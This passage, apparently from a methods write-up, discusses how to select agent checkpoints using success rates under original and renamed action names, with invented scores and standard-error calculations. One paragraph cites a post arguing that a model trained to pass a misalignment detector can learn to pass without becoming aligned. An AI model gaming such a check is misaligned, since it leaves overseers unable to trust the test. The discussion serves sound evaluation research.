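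*SignalReasoner* (2026) likewise reports that, for a 3-billion-parameter model solving signal-processing problems, the last fine-tuning checkpoint led to noticeably worse final accuracy than an earlier one. It attributes this to the model's outputs having become too uniform for reinforcement learning to explore alternatives. The biography experiment does not fit this account well. Between steps 3,000 and 4,000, the model's average uncertainty about its next token fell by almost half, yet the result after reinforcement learning stayed about the same. Uniform outputs may do harm only when the model has settled on the wrong approach.

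*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes how long fine-tuning can help a model that will be used as it is but hurt one that will then be trained with reinforcement learning. The choice of training method can have the same effect. In *PriFT* (2026), a variant of fine-tuning called DFT produced a stronger model than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning.

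If an agent has memorised action names, reinforcement learning on the original interface may not correct this, because using the old names still earns the reward. A developer who relies on this stage to fix a brittle checkpoint would have to vary the names during training, or at least test the agent with new names before and after.

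## Choosing when to stop with renamed-interface scores

A developer who tests every checkpoint under new action names has at least two success curves and needs a rule for choosing a checkpoint from them. Gu and colleagues recommend using the renamed-interface scores in selection, because success under the original names alone can favour a more brittle checkpoint. But nobody has tested which way of combining the scores picks the best agents, so the comparison of rules below relies on reasoning, illustrated with invented scores. Researchers have tested the standard statistical methods for estimating sampling error elsewhere, but not on renamed actions.

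### Five rules applied to one set of scores

Suppose a developer trains an agent for eight epochs and saves checkpoints after epochs 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each checkpoint attempts the same 144 tasks (the size of AgentBench's Linux terminal test), once with the original names and once with synonyms. The invented scores are:

| Epoch | Original success | Renamed success | Renaming gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
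| 2 | 27% | 16% | 11 points |
| 4 | 28% | 24% | 4 points |
| 8 | 29% | 21% | 8 points |

Five possible rules lead to three different choices:

| Rule | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|
| Highest original success | Epoch 8 |
| Smallest gap | Epoch 1 |
| Highest renamed success | Epoch 4 |
| Highest worst-case score (the lower of the two) | Epoch 4 |
| Highest renamed success among checkpoints within one standard error of the best original score | Epoch 4 |

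Choosing by original success gains one point over epoch 4 on the old names and loses three on the new ones.

Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap is a bad rule, because an agent can have a small gap by failing at most tasks. Epoch 1 has a smaller gap than epoch 4 but does worse on both interfaces, and an agent that never finished a task would have no gap. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, Agent-FLAN scored 0 per cent with the original labels, 5 with synonyms and 0 with symbols, while the 70-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 50, 45 and 35. A developer who minimised the gap would choose Agent-FLAN. The ratio of renamed to original success, which Rabanser and colleagues use, also favours epoch 1, at 0.95 against 0.86 for epoch 4. It is undefined for an agent that scores zero on the original interface.

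Choosing by renamed success avoids this problem but ignores scores on the original interface. If a fifth checkpoint scored 22 per cent with the original names and 25 with the new ones, a developer following this rule would choose it over epoch 4. The developer would give up 6 points on names the agent may use every day for a 1-point gain on names it may never see.

In that situation, the worst-case rule would keep epoch 4, because the fifth checkpoint's lower score is only 22. When renamed success is always the lower score, the two rules agree. But with several sets of new names, one confusing word, such as "exec" in the terminal, can determine the choice of checkpoint. The developer can reduce this risk by first testing the untrained model and replacing any names that also lower its score.

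The last rule selects the checkpoint with the highest renamed success among those whose original success is within one standard error of the best. The best original score is 29 per cent, with a standard error of 3.8 points, so the cutoff is 25.2 per cent. Epochs 2, 4 and 8 qualify, and epoch 4 has the highest renamed success of the three.

### How much of a lead could be chance

For tasks that the agent either passes or fails, the standard error of a success rate is

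$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of tasks. It is about 3.6 points for a 25 per cent success rate on 144 tasks and 11 points for 50 per cent on 20 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that this formula tends to overstate the error of graded scores, such as the average rewards in WebShop and SciWorld. For those, the developer should divide the standard deviation of the task scores by $\sqrt{n}$.

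Comparing two checkpoints adds the error of the second score. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

If the checkpoints from epochs 4 and 8 had attempted different tasks, $\rho$ would be zero and their 3-point difference in renamed success would have a standard error of 4.9 points. Using the same tasks reduces the error because both checkpoints tend to fail the hard ones, and those shared failures cancel out. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.5 points. For two checkpoints from one training run, $\rho$ may well be higher.

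Epoch 4 completed roughly 34 tasks and epoch 8 roughly 30. This lead would not be convincing even if epoch 4 had completed every task that epoch 8 did, plus four more. If two equally good checkpoints differed on four tasks, one of them would complete all four by chance one time in eight. The developer can reasonably keep epoch 4, but should not report that it is better than epoch 8.

A change in the gap is even harder to measure because it combines four scores. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the change is about twice that of a single score, or 7 points in this example. The gap narrows by 7 points between epochs 2 and 4, so even this apparently large recovery is only one standard error. A developer can reduce the error by calculating the change for each task and then averaging, if every checkpoint attempted the same tasks under both sets of names.

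A task that is hard under one set of new names is usually hard under another, so testing 144 tasks under two sets does not give 288 independent results. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on a reading test about three times too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. The same method would work for tasks and their renamed versions.

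Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the developer in the example would need about 1,500 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 3-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Where tasks are scarce, repeated attempts at each one can help. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. However, repetition reduces only the noise from the model's randomness, not the uncertainty about whether these tasks represent the ones the agent will face.

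The simple formula is unreliable on very small tests. The 13-billion-parameter AgentLM completed none of AgentBench's ALFWorld tasks when symbols replaced the reply labels, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. If the ALFWorld test had 20 tasks, as the scores suggest, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 per cent. In the paper's simulations, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time even with 100 questions.

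### How far below the best score to look

The one-standard-error rule comes from work by Breiman and colleagues on decision trees. They chose the simplest tree whose estimated error was within one standard error of the lowest. The version for checkpoints replaces simplicity with success on the renamed interface, so evidence about the original rule applies only loosely.

The evidence for the one-standard-error rule is mixed. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) reports simulations of regression models in which the rule usually identified the relevant variables better than choosing the model with the lowest error did, but often predicted worse. The estimated standard error could also be 50 to 100 per cent too high or too low, mainly because cross-validation trains several models on overlapping data. A developer who scores finished checkpoints on independent tasks does not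 have that particular problem.

There is also no strong reason to use exactly one standard error. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) calls the threshold a convention and notes that a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would correspond to about 1.6 standard errors. In the invented example, both widths include epochs 2, 4 and 8 and exclude epoch 1.

In Gu and colleagues' ALFWorld results, the width of the tolerance would change which model is chosen. The untrained Qwen3-8B succeeds on 46 per cent of tasks with the original names and 47 per cent with synonyms, while the trained model scores 51 and 36.5. If the developer counts both as candidates, a tolerance of one standard error on 200 tasks sets the cutoff at 47.5 per cent with the original names, which narrowly excludes the untrained model. A tolerance of 1.6 standard errors lowers the cutoff to 45.3, and the untrained model is then chosen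 for its much higher success with synonyms. The worst-case rule would also choose it. Developers should therefore include the starting model among the candidates and decide before testing how much success with the original names they would give up.

A tolerance based on the standard error also widens as the test gets smaller. With only 20 tasks, a best score of 29 per cent would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so epoch 1 would qualify.

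The ordinary rule also ignores that all the candidates share the same test data. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics study, modifies the rule to account for this, because the original chose models with far too few resonances. In *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (2026), choosing the simplest model within one paired standard error of the best identified the correct model in 184 of 200 simulated datasets. For checkpoints, the paired standard error is about the same as the ordinary one when the correlation between their scores is 0.5, and smaller when the correlation is higher. At a correlation of 0.8, the tolerance in the example would shrink from 3.8 points to about 2.4, and epoch 4 would still qualify.

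Developers already use two-step rules with other diagnostics. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trained a model to adapt an agent's harness to each task. It first excluded any checkpoint whose outputs had become too uniform, then chose among the rest by their pass rate on 99 software problems. In one case this removed the checkpoint with the highest pass rate, 52.5 per cent, and left one with 49.5 per cent, a difference of three problems. Excluding a checkpoint with a known warning sign therefore lowered measured performance very little.

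A fixed tolerance is simpler to state, but the developer still needs a plan for when no checkpoint qualifies. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes such a case for a Tamil language model. Before the pilot runs, the developers decided to take the earliest checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score, provided it also passed tests of translation, tool use, identity and crisis responses. No checkpoint passed them all. The developers waived one identity question, on which the model accepted a false claim about what it had said earlier, and made step 700 their finalist. They list the waiver as a departure from their plan and the question as a remaining failure of the released model. A developer using renamed-interface scores could also find that no checkpoint reaches the required score, and should decide in advance whether to relax the requirement or retrain.

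### Stopping and selecting

Stopping training as soon as the gap widens would work badly in the invented example. The gap grows from 1 point to 11 between epochs 1 and 2, so the developer would stop at epoch 2. They could then go back to epoch 1, which scores 20 per cent with the original names and 19 with the new ones, or keep epoch 2, which scores 27 and 16. Both checkpoints score lower than epoch 4 on both interfaces. The widening could also be noise, since 10 points is only about one and a half standard errors if the four scores' errors are independent.

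Gu and colleagues saw the same kind of fall and recovery in the database environment, so stopping too soon is a real risk. It is safer to fix the length of training in advance, save a checkpoint at each planned test, and choose among them after the run ends. This also lets the learning rate complete its planned decline. Each checkpoint takes roughly 16 gigabytes of storage for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter.

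*Paritok-4B* (2026) illustrates this approach with a model that shortens the text a coding agent has to read. Its developers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and, after training, compared the last five on 100 examples unlike the training data. The final checkpoint scored best on two measures of text overlap, but they released step 2,000 because it was the only one that passed all four tests on real workloads. They acknowledge that someone using only their published scores would choose step 2,200. A developer who uses renamed scores as a second test should publish them with the original scores so that readers can reproduce the choice.

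When computing time is limited, stopping early can still make sense if both curves have been flat, relative to the standard error, for several tests. If renamed success is still rising when the planned run ends, a longer run may be worthwhile, even if original success has levelled off.

In SciWorld, Gu and colleagues found a gap between scores with the original names and scores with new names that lasted through all eight epochs. If no saved checkpoint does well enough with new names, a better stopping rule cannot help, and the developer has to change the training data, for example by varying the action names in the recorded runs. The target should be the untrained model's gap, not zero, because Qwen3-8B already did somewhat worse with new names in SciWorld before training.

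### What the extra tests cost

Each additional set of names requires another full pass through the test tasks. Interface Reliance requires two more passes, one for each listing order. The next table estimates how many model calls it would take to test eight checkpoints on the 144 terminal tasks, assuming 7.7 calls per run, the average length of the terminal runs in AgentInstruct.

| Tests at each checkpoint | Runs | Model calls |
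|---|---|---|
| Original names | 1,152 | 8,900 |
| Original names and synonyms | 2,304 | 17,700 |
| Original names, synonyms and symbols | 3,456 | 26,600 |
| All three, plus Interface Reliance | 5,760 | 44,400 |

The renamed runs may cost more than this, since an agent that keeps writing invalid actions can continue until it reaches the step limit.

With the one-standard-error rule, the developer can use fewer runs by testing all eight checkpoints with the original names and only those within the tolerance with the new ones. If three qualify, the total is 1,584 runs instead of 2,304. However, the developer no longer sees the full renamed curve and may not notice that a gap is still closing.

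When the budget is tight, Interface Reliance is the first test to drop, because it does not measure success under new names. Its two passes would be more useful for choosing a checkpoint if the developer used them for a second set of synonyms or for repeated attempts.

Some methods choose a checkpoint without validation tests. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints by the rewards they earned during training on the examples where the model was most uncertain. It reports that this works as well as or better than validation-based selection. However, rewards earned only on the original interface cannot show whether the agent depends on the old names.

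### Keeping one set of names unseen

Renamed scores are also subject to the same-item optimism that Chang and colleagues measured, because the winning score is partly luck. If four checkpoints all had a true success rate of 25 per cent on 144 tasks, the best score would be about 3.7 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. With eight checkpoints, it would be about 5 points too high. Testing all the checkpoints on the same tasks reduces this error but does not remove it.

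The problem gets worse if the developer uses the same synonyms to compare many training runs. Someone who tries ten mixtures of training data and keeps the one that does best with "press" has tuned the agent to "press", even if that word never appeared in training. The score is then a worse guide to how the agent will do with other names.

Training directly on the test names would do much more damage. The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the difference with a test for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose that 10 per cent of models are aligned, and that the test passes 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. If developers keep training new models independently until one passes, that model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned:

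$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

According to the post, if a model is trained to pass the test, the chance that it is aligned would probably stay near 10 per cent, because it can learn to pass without becoming aligned. Similarly, success with "press" stops being evidence that an agent reads its prompt once training has taught it to write "press".

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a commenter on the post objects that real training methods tend to succeed or fail together. Checkpoints from a single run are even more closely related. If all eight have memorised the old names, picking the one with the highest renamed score still selects a checkpoint that has memorised them. The post also describes accepting the first model that passes, whereas picking the highest of several scores is more likely to select a checkpoint that scored well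 by luck.

The developer should therefore set aside one set of new names before training and use it only once, on the chosen checkpoint. If the developer selects that checkpoint with synonyms, a second set of synonyms is better for this final test than symbols, because a lower score with symbols could mean only that symbols are harder. Testing the untrained model with the reserved names would show how hard they are.

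If the chosen checkpoint happened to suit these 144 tasks, it will probably suit them under new names too, so the final test should ideally use new tasks as well. Reserving half of the 144 tasks for that test would raise the standard error at 25 per cent success from 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points. With a small benchmark, the developer may have to write more tasks or accept a less precise result.

### When original success is the right score

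If the agent will always work with the names it saw in training, success under those names is the right basis for choosing a checkpoint. Testing it with new names would waste computing time.

If the names may change, the developer can weight the two scores. Let $p$ be the share of future tasks that will use new names. In the invented example, the expected success rates are

$$\text{epoch 4: } 28 - 4p \qquad\qquad \text{epoch 8: } 29 - 8p$$

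in per cent, and the two are equal at $p = 0.25$. Epoch 4 is the better choice if more than a quarter of future tasks will use new names, and epoch 8 if fewer will. Sampling error makes that threshold very uncertain, because it depends on leads of one and three points. The calculation is still useful when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. It also assumes that the names in the test are about as difficult as the ones the agent will meet, which the developer can check only by testing more than one set.
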